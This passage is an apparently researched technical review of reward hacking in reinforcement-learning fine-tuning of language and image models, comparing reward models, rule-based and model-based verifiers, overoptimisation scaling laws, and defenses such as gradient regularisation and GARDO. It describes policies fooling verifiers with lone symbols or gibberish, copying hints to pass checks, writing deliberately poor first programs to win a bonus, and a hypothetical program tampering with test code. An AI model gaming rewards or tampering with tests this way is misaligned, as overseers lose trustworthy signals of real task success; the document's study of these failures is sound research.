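Adding 100 to every score leaves this loss unchanged. The spread of scores also differs between models. For one version of Skywork, a widely used reward model, the standard deviation is about 13.6, according to figures in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (Bhaskar, Ye and Chen, 2025). If a developer added a rule worth 0 or 1 directly to such a score, it would have little effect on the total.

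### A bonus for one word

Bhaskar and colleagues tested how quickly a policy exploits an error in a learned reward. They added 6.81 points, half a standard deviation, to Skywork's score whenever a response contained the word "absolutely". They trained two versions of Llama-3.1-8B with this reward, one that reasons at length before responding and one that responds directly. The table shows the share of responses that contained the word.

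| Training step | Responds directly | Reasons first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 1% |
| 40 | 3% | 15% |
| 70 | 19% | 96% |
| 100 | 95% | 96% |

The slow start is consistent with policy gradient training, which changes the probabilities of common outputs faster than those of rare ones. When 3% of responses contain the word, only 22% of groups of eight include it, so the bonus has no effect on most updates. As the word becomes more common, more groups include it and it spreads faster.

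The effect of a bonus of half a standard deviation depends on its size relative to the score differences within a group. For ArmoRM, only about a quarter of the variance in scores came from differences between answers to the same prompt. If the same is true of Skywork, and 13.6 is the standard deviation over all prompts, then the bonus was worth a full standard deviation within a group.

In this experiment, the researchers knew which word to look for. With the unmodified Skywork reward, they measured four habits that people often associate with reward hacking. After training, the model that responds directly wrote 166 more words and 6.8 more bullet points per response. The share of its responses that ended by inviting the user to continue rose by 18 percentage points, and the share that contained self-praise rose by 11. The reasoning model added fewer bullet points, but the share of its responses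 that contained self-praise rose by 22 points. Some readers may like longer answers and lists, so these changes are not necessarily all errors, but self-praise seems unlikely to make a response more useful.

The learned reward also missed things that a simple rule could check. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions such as avoiding commas. Training with Skywork lowered the direct model's IFEval score from 50.5 to 36.8, while its score on WildBench, a test of chat responses scored from −100 to 100, rose from −10.6 to 33.2. Bhaskar and colleagues attribute the IFEval drop to the reward model, which does not reliably detect whether a response follows such instructions.

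The choice of reward model made a large difference too. The reasoning model started with an average score of 11.5 on three chat tests. Training raised this to 39.0 with a newer version of Skywork but only to 14.8 with ArmoRM.

### Counting only the errors that matter

Developers would like to identify the better reward model before they train with it. Ordinary accuracy predicts the result poorly, partly because it counts harmless errors. Shang and colleagues therefore propose harm-aware accuracy. Let $y^+$ be the better response, $y^-$ the worse one, and $\bar V$ the average score of the current policy's outputs for that prompt. Harm-aware accuracy counts the pair as correct if

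$$r_P(y^-) < \max\{r_P(y^+),\, \bar V\}.$$

Suppose the better response scores 0.3 and the worse one 0.4. If the policy's average is 0.5, the measure does not count the mistake, because both responses score below average and will tend to become less probable. If the average is 0.35, the measure counts the mistake, because training will tend to reinforce the worse response.

In the experiments with 13 reward models, harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gain in ground truth reward better than ordinary accuracy did, though its correlation with the gain stayed below 0.4. Choosing the reward model with the highest harm-aware accuracy also usually came closer to the best available gain than choosing by ordinary accuracy. Giving more weight to responses the policy was likely to produce didn't consistently help.

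The definition points to two reasons the correlation may be weak. A reward model can do well on the measure even if it makes the harmful error of scoring an excellent response below average. The measure also does not account for the distance between scores, so the flattened version of ArmoRM, which made learning very slow, would get a perfect result.

### Errors that grow as the policy moves

A reward model learns from a fixed set of responses, but fine-tuning moves the policy towards responses that may be quite different from those. In their survey, Liu, Xu and colleagues find that many reward models become less reliable when the subject, difficulty or format of the reasoning changes.

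Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect of this movement. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges, trained proxies on its labels, and then optimised policies against the proxies. The gold score first rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score under reinforcement learning follows

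$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the size of the reward model and the amount of data behind it. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, for example, the gain peaks at 1.36 when the divergence is 7.4, and is back to zero when the divergence reaches 55. A KL penalty let the policy reach a higher proxy score at a given divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score there.

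Overoptimisation also occurs in direct alignment methods, which train the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgments as the gold score and found that the same formula fitted well, with about half the error of a quadratic curve.

Gao and colleagues did not find a clear rule for how the amount of preference data affects the curve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the achievable gain grows roughly as

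$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\, K\}}.$$

Once the distance $K$ from the starting policy exceeds about $\log M$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, moving further brings no more benefit and risks overoptimisation. Increasing $M$ from 1,000 to a million doubles $\log M$ but raises the limit on the gain by only about 41%.

To test this, Aouad and colleagues trained proxy reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the gold score. They optimised by picking the best of many samples or by reweighting samples, so the result may not hold exactly for policy gradient training.

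### Correct answers that a rule rejects

A rule doesn't depend on preference data, but it can reject a correct answer because it is written differently from the reference answer. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, give the examples of "3 hours" and "180 minutes", or $0.5\pi$ and 90° in geometry. They tested three popular rule-based mathematics verifiers on answers from a strong reasoning model, using GPT-4o's judgments as the standard after checking that these closely matched human ones. More than 99% of the answers the verifiers accepted were correct, but on average they accepted only 86% of correct answers, and 78% on the difficult Skywork-OR1 problems.

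The verifiers also missed more correct answers from stronger models, which solve problems with more complicated answers. A rule's errors can therefore change as the policy improves, even though the rule stays the same.

In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) studied answers such as matrices, sets and piecewise functions. They collected 168 cases in which Math-Verify, a popular rule-based checker, disagreed with OpenAI's o3 model. Human labels showed that o3 was right in 94% of them. The sample contains only disagreements, so it doesn't show how often either verifier is wrong overall. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) adds that Math-Verify can misjudge problems with several answers.

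If a rule rejected a random 14% of correct answers, the expected gradient would shrink by only 14%. But real rejections cluster on certain problems, and if the rule rejects every correct answer to a problem, the policy learns nothing from that problem. In Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic task, the policy avoided rejection by writing its answers in another format. Reformatting is easy for a decimal number but may be impossible for a long expression that the rule can't parse.

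Huang and colleagues reduced the problem by using a language model as a second check. The rule checks every answer first, and the language model checks only those that the rule rejects. This recovers some correct answers without overturning any of the rule's acceptances. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with this combined check and measured its average accuracy on six mathematics tests at the best point in each run.

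| Verifier | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 41.0% |
| Rule only | 55.0% |
| Rule, then a 1.5-billion-parameter language model | 57.3% |
| Rule, then the same language model fine-tuned as a verifier | 55.6% |

The second check added 2.3 points and lengthened training by 25.7%. The gain was 3.6 points on science problems, where the rule accepted only 47% of correct answers.

### When the verifier is a language model

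The last row of the table is surprising, because fine-tuning made the language model a better verifier by the usual measures. Among answers that the rule had rejected, it found 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and 73% of the answers it accepted were correct, up from 68%. But after about 450 training iterations, the policy's reward jumped while GPT-4o's assessment of the same answers fell. The policy had learned to answer with a single symbol, such as an opening curly bracket, or with long gibberish.

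Huang and colleagues then attacked a range of verifiers directly, using 13 kinds of fake answer on 471 problems. The fine-tuned verifier accepted lone symbols and similar empty answers 29.5% of the time. The version without fine-tuning accepted them 23.6% of the time, but the policy trained with it never exploited this weakness. This version also accepted gibberish about twice as often as the fine-tuned one. A verifier's acceptance rate for fake answers is therefore a poor guide to whether a policy will exploit it.

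Verifiers that give a verdict directly, without writing out their reasoning, were much harder to fool. xVerify-3B, for example, accepted at most about 1% of the fake answers in each of the main categories, and in training its reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is because text in an answer can steer a verifier's written reasoning, which these verifiers don't produce. Larger verifiers were also harder to fool, but not reliably. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 1.2% of the fake answers on average, but Qwen2.5-Math-72B, a version specialised in mathematics, accepted 12%.

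### What a rule leaves out

Rules can also accept wrong answers. Moya and colleagues trained Qwen2-0.5B to replace the digits in a sequence according to instructions, with a verifier that checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint that had the right last two digits but had errors earlier in the sequence, so copying the hint was enough to pass. The model first learned from a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% copied hints and 40% answers the verifier would reject. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of its answers to new prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

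The verifier gave correct answers and copied hints the same reward, so it isn't obvious why copying won. Let $p$ be the share of answers that pass and $q$ the share of those that are copied hints. If correct, copied and rejected answers each had a separate logit, Moya and colleagues' equation would reduce to

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{\Pr(\text{copied})}{\Pr(\text{correct})} = p(1-p)(2q-1).$$

The more common kind of passing answer then increases its lead over the other. The training mixture contained equal amounts of both, so a small advantage could decide the outcome. Copying probably had that advantage because it works the same way on every prompt, so learning it on one prompt makes it more likely on the others.

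Wrong answers that pass the check can reduce accuracy even when they start as a minority. In a simpler simulation whose outputs shared features, starting with 30% of the passing answers wrong made accuracy rise and then fall, while starting with only 10% wrong let it keep rising. In the language model, Moya and colleagues' correction solved the problem with limited extra checking. Auditing a quarter of the accepted answers raised final accuracy to 95.2%, and auditing all of them raised it to 97.2%.

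The chart with overlapping text in *MM-ReCoder* is a milder case. It still scores 1 because no rule measures whether the text is readable. Another rule in the same paper did more damage. The model wrote a program, saw the resulting chart and wrote a second program. The reward was the second program's score, plus a bonus of 0.1 if it was better than the first. The model learned to earn the bonus easily by writing very poor first programs. Only 64.5% of the first programs ran, compared with 91.8% without the bonus.

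DeepSeek saw a similar gap in a much larger run. It trained R1-Zero with rewards based only on rules for correctness and format. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but the model's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For R1, its successor, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the right language. This made the reasoning easier to read but slightly reduced performance.

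### Combining the two

DeepSeek chose rule-based rewards for reasoning tasks because it had found that policies exploit neural reward models during large-scale training. Retraining the reward models would also take much more computing power and complicate training. A developer who relies on a learned reward may have to retrain it repeatedly, because its errors change as the policy changes.

DeepSeek used learned rewards for general requests, where no rule could measure helpfulness. R1's final stage of reinforcement learning lasted 1,700 steps, but DeepSeek added the general prompts and preference rewards only for the last 400, because longer training on those rewards could lead to reward hacking. Bhaskar and colleagues also chose the reward by prompt type, using a learned reward for chat and a rule for mathematics. They trained on equal numbers of chat and mathematics prompts, and both abilities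 improved.

*MM-ReCoder* instead adds the two kinds of reward for every chart. Its learned reward comes from Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which rates the chart's type, layout, text, data, style and clarity. The table shows the effect of changing the weights on the two rewards, and a format check gets the remaining 0.1. The rule-based score uses the same rules as the reward, while GPT-4o separately judges overall quality.

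| Weight on rules | Weight on learned judge | Rule-based score | GPT-4o's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 84.8 | 78.6 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 84.3 | 83.7 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 84.2 | 85.3 |
| 0 | 0.9 | 78.2 | 83.8 |

A weight of only 0.1 on the judge produced most of the improvement in GPT-4o's score. GRPO's normalisation may explain this. When all the charts in a group satisfy the rules equally well, only the judge's scores differ, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the judge's weight, so those differences count fully. Running the judge took 32 GPUs, in addition to the 128 that trained the model.

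*Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) uses the rule to set the range of scores and a learned model to rank answers within that range. For example, wrong answers might score between 0 and 0.05 and correct ones between 0.95 and 1. No wrong answer can then outscore a correct one, but scores still vary within a group of wrong answers. The narrow ranges are meant to keep the learned model's influence small. However, GRPO usually divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, so this works only in groups that contain both correct and wrong answers. If the answers were all correct or all wrong, the learned model's scores would determine the whole update.

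Huang and colleagues recommend using a rule alone when it recognises nearly all correct answers and accepts almost no wrong ones. If the rule misses many correct answers, they suggest adding a language model as a second check, preferably one that outputs a verdict directly. This advice assumes an answer key, which chat and creative writing lack, and training on mathematics is a weak substitute for training on chat prompts. In Bhaskar and colleagues' comparison, Qwen2.5-7B scored below −65 on WildBench before any fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning on mathematics with a rule raised its score to 4.9, while reinforcement learning on chat prompts with the Skywork reward model raised it to 22.2.

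## Sharp reward surfaces and reward hacking

A reward is sharp if its score can jump when an image changes imperceptibly. Sharpness matters most for image models trained by differentiating the reward. The survey *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025) notes that this method raises the reward faster than reinforcement learning does but is risky when the reward model is imperfect.

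Image classifiers have a similar weakness. An adversarial example is an image altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. The alteration works because many tiny effects add up. A colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 colour values, each with 256 possible levels. Suppose that moving any one value by one level changes a score by 0.0000004. Moving every value one level in the direction that helps raises the score by 0.31, while moving every value one level up or down at random typically changes it by only 0.00035, nearly 900 times less. Random noise is therefore almost harmless, but the gradient shows which way to move each value to raise the score.

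Clark and colleagues showed that fine-tuning can exploit this weakness. They produced "diffusion adversarial examples" for the prompts "bear", "dog" and "mouse", with "cat" as the target class. A model trained on a learned preference score could similarly add patterns that raise the score without improving the picture.

### Training on the lowest nearby score

To compute sharpness, Kim and Sim need the lowest score within a distance $\rho$ of an image. Finding it exactly would take a long search, so they take one step of length $\rho$ in the direction that lowers the score fastest:

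$$S \approx \mathbb{E}_x\left[r(x) - r\left(x - \rho\,\frac{\nabla_x r(x)}{\|\nabla_x r(x)\|}\right)\right].$$

When $\rho$ is small, sharpness is roughly $\rho$ times the length of the gradient. Multiplying the reward by 10 also multiplies its sharpness by 10, so we can't use it to compare reward models with different scales.

Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning (RSA-FT) trains on the lowest nearby score instead of the score itself. For example, a good picture might score 0.80 and never drop below 0.79 within the chosen distance, while a bad one scores 1.00 but drops to 0.50, so RSA-FT favours the good picture, whereas ordinary training favours the bad one.

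Each training step has four parts:

1. Generate an image and compute the gradient of its score with respect to the pixels and the model's weights.
2. Shift the image a distance $\rho$ in the direction that lowers the score fastest.
3. Shift the weights a distance $\rho_w$ in the direction that lowers the score fastest.
4. Compute the gradient with both shifts in place, and use it to update the original weights.

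The weight shift comes from sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which looks for weights whose neighbours also perform well. Shifting the weights also changes the image, but only in ways the image model can produce. Kim and Sim tried distances of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, and 0.01 worked best for both shifts.

### Sharpness and image quality

To test whether sharpness accompanies reward hacking, Kim and Sim trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with Clark and colleagues' DRaFT method, using HPSv2 as the reward. During training, they tracked HPSv2's sharpness and the scores from PickScore and ImageReward, two other models of human preferences. Sharpness was negatively correlated with both PickScore (−0.802) and ImageReward (−0.669).

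These correlations are weak evidence that sharpness causes hacking, because all the measurements come from successive points in training. If sharpness rises steadily while PickScore falls steadily, their correlation will be close to −1 even if neither affects the other. The number of training steps would predict PickScore just as well. Kim and Sim also chose the one-step measure because it correlated better than multi-step versions, which may make the relationship look stronger than it is. Comparing models with equal HPSv2 scores but different sharpness would be a better test.

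Experiments that change the training method provide more direct evidence. The table shows results on the HPSv2 test prompts. The version of DRaFT used here differentiates through only the last denoising step, while AlignProp differentiates through a random number of steps. ReFL skips from an intermediate step to an estimate of the finished picture.

| Training | HPSv2 (training reward) | PickScore | ImageReward |
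|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.57 | 20.55 | −0.069 |
| DRaFT | 26.87 | 20.67 | 0.126 |
| DRaFT with RSA-FT | 28.28 | 20.91 | 0.191 |
| AlignProp | 24.93 | 20.21 | 0.032 |
| AlignProp with RSA-FT | 32.02 | 21.53 | 0.528 |
| ReFL | 34.95 | 21.96 | 0.794 |
| ReFL with RSA-FT | 35.81 | 22.13 | 0.903 |

RSA-FT improved every score, but it isn't clear that it did so by preventing reward hacking. A hacked model should have a high training reward and poor scores elsewhere. The main problem with AlignProp alone was that it barely improved its training reward, HPSv2, which rose by 1.4 points, compared with 11.4 for ReFL. The fall in its PickScore is the only sign of hacking in the table. RSA-FT may have helped mostly by making AlignProp's optimisation more effective.

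Shifting only the image raised AlignProp's HPSv2 score to 30.98, and shifting only the weights raised it to 31.56, so either shift alone gives most of the benefit. With DRTune, a fourth method, either shift alone slightly lowered PickScore. DRTune's ImageReward score with RSA-FT is uncertain because Kim and Sim report it as 1.452 in one table and 0.903 in another. They did not test random shifts of the same size, which would show whether the direction matters.

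### Other explanations for the gains

PickScore and ImageReward are also learned models of human preferences, so they may share HPSv2's mistakes. Kim and Sim therefore asked 17 people to compare images from two larger models, SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3. They preferred the RSA-FT images 57% to 65% of the time for visual quality and 57% to 68% of the time for how well the images matched the prompt. Kim and Sim acknowledge that the study is too small for firm conclusions. It also did not include AlignProp or DRaFT on Stable Diffusion 1.5, so it can't confirm the largest gain.

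RSA-FT's gains can't all come from keeping the model close to its starting point, as a KL penalty does. Kim and Sim compared the fine-tuned model's images with the original model's using the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how much two sets of images differ. RSA-FT reduced this distance from 76 to 49 with ReFL but increased it from 89 to 93 with DRTune.

The image shift is also puzzlingly small. If the distance of 0.01 applies to a whole 512 by 512 picture with colour values from 0 to 1, the average shift is about 0.00001 per value. The gap between adjacent levels on a 256-level colour scale is about 0.004, which is hundreds of times larger. A shift this small can avoid only extremely narrow peaks in the reward.

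Many known reward hacks are much broader than small pixel changes. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) describes models that settle on a few styles, colours or templates, or leave out the background. People can easily see these changes, and a tiny shift in the pixels would not undo them. Adversarial examples are therefore a better comparison for hidden pixel patterns than for these hacks.

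Other researchers blame the training method instead of the reward's shape. *Explore or Converge?* (2026) attributes hacking to using the same reward for every denoising step, although different steps do different work. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) argues that maximising the average reward makes hacking unavoidable, however good the reward is. This argument is convincing for the loss of diversity, since a policy maximises its average reward by always producing the highest-scoring image. But if the reward is exactly what the developer wants, maximising it isn't hacking in the usual sense. RSA-FT also maximises an average score, so it can't guarantee diversity.

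A developer can also make the reward model less sensitive. Kim and Sim consider this impractical because a robust reward model would need more capacity and more labelled data. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a milder version, which randomly changes the brightness, contrast and saturation of images and adds pixel noise while training a reward model on about 5 million human votes. Random noise almost never matches the worst possible change, so this training does not rule out adversarial patterns. The system includes a separate penalty for observed reward hacks.

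### Flat regions in a language model's parameters

Text can't change by arbitrarily small amounts, but a language model's parameters can. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, therefore look for parameters where small changes hardly affect the average reward $J(\theta)$. They add a penalty on the length of the policy gradient:

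$$\max_\theta \; J(\theta) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\|\nabla_\theta J(\theta)\|^2.$$

The gradient is zero at the top of any peak, sharp or flat, but noisy training updates keep moving the policy off the top. On a sharp peak, even a small move produces a large gradient, so the gradient penalty favours flatter peaks.

Computing the penalty's own gradient exactly would be expensive, so Ackermann and colleagues estimate it from two policy gradients. They compute the usual gradient $g_1$, move the parameters to $\theta - \varepsilon g_1$, where the reward is slightly lower, and compute a second gradient $g_2$ there. They then return to the original parameters and update them with

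$$g = g_1 + \gamma\,\frac{g_2 - g_1}{\varepsilon}.$$

In the mathematics experiments, both $\gamma$ and $\varepsilon$ were 0.001, so $g$ was equal to $g_2$. Kim and Sim's weight shift is almost the same, but its length is fixed. Both gradients use the same outputs and rewards, so the second adds little computing time. In one set-up, generating the answers took 7.4 seconds, and the second gradient lengthened the update from 0.06 to 0.15 seconds.

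### Why a flat region might have a more accurate reward

Ackermann and colleagues argue that penalising the gradient favours parameters where small changes barely lower the average reward. They add that, under certain assumptions, a policy with such parameters rarely produces two similar outputs with very different proxy scores. If the true reward can't change sharply between similar outputs, any such pair must involve an error in the proxy.

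The last step gives a lower bound on the proxy's error. Let $\delta$ be the greatest distance at which two outputs count as similar, and let $L$ be the fastest rate at which the true reward can change. If $P$ is the share of output pairs that are similar but have proxy scores more than $K$ apart, then the proxy's preference loss exceeds that of the true reward by at least

$$2\,\bigl(\sigma(K) - \sigma(L\delta)\bigr)^2 P,$$

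where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ and $K$ is greater than $L\delta$. For example, if the true rewards of two similar answers differ by at most 0.2, people should prefer the better one at most 55% of the time. A proxy gap of more than 2 implies a preference of more than 88%. The excess loss is then at least 0.22 times the share of such pairs.

The argument assumes continuous outputs drawn from a normal distribution, whereas language models choose discrete tokens. It also requires a measure of distance between answers, and changing one digit can make a correct answer wrong. Even under its assumptions, the theorem shows only that certain sharp regions contain reward errors, not that flat regions are free of them.

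### Gradient regularisation compared with a KL penalty

Unlike a KL penalty, gradient regularisation lets the policy move any distance from its starting point but discourages it from settling where the reward changes sharply. Ackermann and colleagues compared the two using a version of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation. The table shows their results for Qwen2.5 models. The chat figures are win rates against reference responses, judged by GPT-4.1 Nano, which also provided the reward model's training labels. The mathematics figures are accuracies on GSM8K.

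| Regularisation | Chat, 3B model | Mathematics, rule-based reward, 1.5B model | Mathematics, language-model judge, 1.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 26.3% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| None | 44.2% | 72.9% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 52.8% | 72.4% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 59.2% | 75.7% | 67.8% |

The last column shows the clearest reward hacking. The judge was a 1.5-billion-parameter language model that was given the correct answer and scored each response from 1 to 5. In similar runs with a smaller policy, the policy learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and invented HTML tags. The gradient's length rose as the hacking began. That timing alone has the same weakness as Kim and Sim's correlations, but penalising the gradient also prevented the collapse, which is stronger evidence that the gradient's length matters.

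The comparison with the KL penalty is less certain for mathematics, where Ackermann and colleagues did not tune the strength of either penalty. For chat, they tuned the KL penalty and tried several learning rates. The best learning rate for gradient regularisation was higher than for the other methods, so its advantage didn't come simply from slower training. When they repeated the whole process three times with a 1.5-billion-parameter chat model, gradient regularisation outperformed the KL penalty by 1.6 to 3.2 points each time.

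Ackermann and colleagues also studied reference resets, which periodically replace the KL penalty's reference policy with the current policy. Each reset lets the policy move further, so in theory $k$ rounds have the same optimum as a single run with a penalty $k$ times weaker. But on a summarisation task, resets raised the win rate of the language model Pythia-1B from 62.2% to 78.1%, and no fixed weaker penalty matched this. Within each round, the gradient, the sharpness and the reward model's error fell together after the reward stopped rising. They see this as indirect gradient regularisation, though the penalty may also help by keeping the policy near a good region found in an earlier round.

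Some of the other results fit the theory less well. Sampling new outputs after shifting the parameters should give a more faithful estimate of the second gradient, but it lowered the best summarisation result from 58.4% to 53.0%. Shifting all the parameters, instead of leaving out the input and output layers, lowered it to 53.6%. These were single runs, and the extra sampling noise may explain the first result. The benefit seems to depend on implementation details that the theory does not cover.

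*Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* provides further evidence that a KL penalty mainly delays hacking. Image models trained with and without the penalty showed similar hacks once they reached similar rewards. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) recommends combining limits on how far the policy moves with methods that regularise the reward's shape. Ackermann and colleagues used their explicit gradient penalty without a KL penalty, so their results don't show whether the combination works better.

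They also warn that gradient regularisation could favour a flat region where the reward is wrong. The bonus for the word "absolutely" in Bhaskar and colleagues' experiment may have created such a region. Once 96% of responses contain the word, a small change in the parameters probably won't remove it, so the reward stays high. A reward with low variance can also make the gradient small, because all the outputs have similar scores.

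### When training never differentiates the reward

GRPO and other policy gradient methods don't use the reward's gradient, so they are much less likely to find adversarial patterns that require hundreds of thousands of coordinated changes. Kim and Sim's image shift needs that gradient, so it doesn't carry over directly to these methods. A developer could average the scores of several slightly altered copies of each image, but this would take more computing power and could miss the worst alterations.

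The weight shift does carry over, because it needs only the gradient of the *average* reward with respect to the policy's parameters, and this average changes smoothly even when the reward is pass-or-fail. *Flat-RLVR* (Kim, Lee and Yoon, 2026) applied SAM to some GRPO updates, using pass-or-fail rewards for mathematics. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, average accuracy on a single attempt was about the same, at 15.2% with SAM and 15.6% without. The share of problems with at least one correct answer in 256 attempts rose from 64.8% to 67.3%, though the uncertainty ranges overlap. The method seems to preserve a wider variety of correct answers, but the experiments did not test reward hacking.

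Policy gradient methods can still hack image rewards, even though they don't use the reward's gradient. *GARDO* (He, Ye et al., 2025) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with GRPO to draw legible text. A text-recognition program read each image, and the reward depended on how many characters were wrong. The text became more accurate, but the images became noisy, with blurred backgrounds. The background doesn't affect this reward as long as the program can read the text, so small changes to a ruined background don't change the score. The reward is flat around these images, so scoring each image by the lowest reward among nearby images would not prevent the hack.

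GARDO instead looks for images whose scores are suspiciously high. It measures an image's uncertainty as its rank in the batch under the training reward minus its average rank under two other reward models. For example, an image that beats 90% of the batch on text accuracy but only 30% and 40% on the other two scores has an uncertainty of $0.90 - 0.35 = 0.55$. GARDO applies a KL penalty only to the most uncertain images, about 10% of them. It also resets the reference policy regularly and gives extra credit to good images that differ from the rest of their group.

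The table shows the results after 600 training steps. HPSv3 and PickScore are preference models that GARDO did not use in training.

| Training | Text accuracy | HPSv3 | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 9.70 | 22.40 |
| GRPO | 0.93 | 8.11 | 21.82 |
| GRPO without division by the standard deviation | 0.92 | 8.32 | 22.05 |
| The same, with a KL penalty on every image | 0.86 | 9.89 | 22.45 |
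| GARDO | 0.92 | 9.75 | 22.41 |

GARDO kept nearly all of GRPO's gain in text accuracy without lowering either preference score. Removing the division by the standard deviation helped only a little. On a second task, which tested whether images contained the right objects, colours and positions, GARDO matched GRPO's accuracy of 0.95. Its HPSv3 score was 9.27, well above GRPO's 6.73 but below the original model's 9.70. GARDO depends on disagreement between reward models, so it can miss a hack that raises all their scores.

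## Whether smoother rewards are easier to hack

Developers often choose pass-or-fail rewards because they expect smooth rewards, meaning finely graded ones, to be easier to hack. The other kind of smoothness, low sharpness, seems to reduce hacking if anything.

The argument against graded rewards is that they give the policy more ways to earn reward without succeeding at the task. With a pass-or-fail reward, the policy gains only when more of its outputs pass, whereas a graded reward also lets it gain from anything that raises the score of a failing output, such as better formatting or a longer answer.

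The argument for graded rewards is that they also reward honest progress, so a hack has less of an advantage over honest attempts. Suppose a policy writes eight programs for a problem with ten tests. Seven are honest and pass 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 tests, and the eighth tampers with the test code to report ten passes. The table shows some of their GRPO advantages.

| Program | Advantage, pass-or-fail reward | Advantage, share of tests passed |
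|---|---|---|
| Tampers with the tests | +2.65 | +1.75 |
| Honest, passes 8 | −0.38 | +0.95 |
| Honest, passes 5 | −0.38 | −0.25 |
| Honest, passes 2 | −0.38 | −1.45 |

The pass-or-fail reward makes tampering more probable and every honest attempt less probable, including the near miss. The graded reward also favours tampering, but it reinforces the best honest programs too. If the policy learns to write correct programs before tampering becomes dominant, tampering no longer earns more reward than honest work. Whether the graded reward is easier to hack depends largely on what the extra grades measure.

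### Partial credit for physics answers

In *Physics-R1*, Yang (2026) trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, which reads images and text, on 2,268 physics problems with two different rewards. The binary reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The five-part reward adds 0.1 for putting an answer in a box, 0.15 for using recognised units and 0.2 for writing a well-formed fraction. On some problems, it also subtracts 0.25 if the answer violates a conservation law. It clips the total between −1 and 1.

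The table shows accuracy on four tests with open-ended answers, after 60 training steps with the same random seed.

| Test | Before training | Binary reward | Five-part reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhysReason | 23.9% | 32.2% | 23.3% |
| OlympiadBench-Physics | 39.3% | 45.4% | 40.5% |
| PhysOlym-A | 8.0% | 25.6% | 19.2% |
| PhysUniBench | 35.3% | 37.0% | 37.7% |

The binary reward clearly outperformed the five-part reward on three tests and roughly tied with it on the fourth. On multiple-choice questions, the five-part reward led by at most 0.6 points.

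Yang argues that the extra reward terms matter only when they change the order of the answers, because the algorithm normalises rewards within each group, which cancels any uniform rescaling. The five-part reward changed the order of 14.3% of the pairs within groups, and 87% of those were pairs of wrong answers. A binary reward scores all wrong answers equally, so in these pairs the extra terms were breaking ties. Yang concludes that the policy learned to present wrong answers better instead of solving more problems.

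In one of Yang's examples, the correct answer is 19.6 newtons, and four of the eight attempts get it right. One wrong attempt answers 42.0 and gets a reward of 0.45 because it includes units and a fraction. Another answers 19.8, which is about 1% off, but gets 0.25 because it has no fraction. After normalisation, the advantage is −0.45 for 42.0 and −0.96 for 19.8. (Yang lists −0.55 and −1.00, which don't follow from the rewards.) A binary reward would give both an advantage of −1. The extra reward terms therefore discourage the near miss more than the answer that is far off.

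The size of the binary reward's advantage is uncertain, because Yang trained only one model with the five-part reward. The PhysReason scores of three models trained with the binary reward had a standard deviation of 6.4 points, so much of the 8.9-point lead there could be due to chance. The leads on OlympiadBench-Physics and PhysOlym-A are more convincing, since the standard deviations on those tests were only 1.5 and 1.7 points.

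It's also unclear whether the five-part reward caused hacking. Yang didn't report whether formatting improved while correctness stalled, and didn't remove the extra terms one at a time. The lower accuracy could mean that the extra terms diluted the signal about correctness. Yang also removed problems that the policy always or never solved (about 22% of the total), so partial credit had little chance to help where it is most useful.

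### Judging a whole response or counting its claims

A second comparison comes from *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025), on training models to make fewer false statements. Both of its rewards check responses against web documents. The binary reward is 1 unless a language model finds something in the response that contradicts the documents. The graded reward, VeriScore, is the share of the response's individual claims that the documents support.

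The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B. AlpacaEval uses a language model to judge the quality of chat responses.

| Training reward | False claims in long responses | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| Binary | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

VeriScore and the binary reward both made long responses much more accurate, but VeriScore also made the model a worse chat assistant. With the smaller Qwen3-4B, VeriScore lowered the AlpacaEval score by less, from 41.7 to 38.4, while the binary reward raised it slightly to 43.0.

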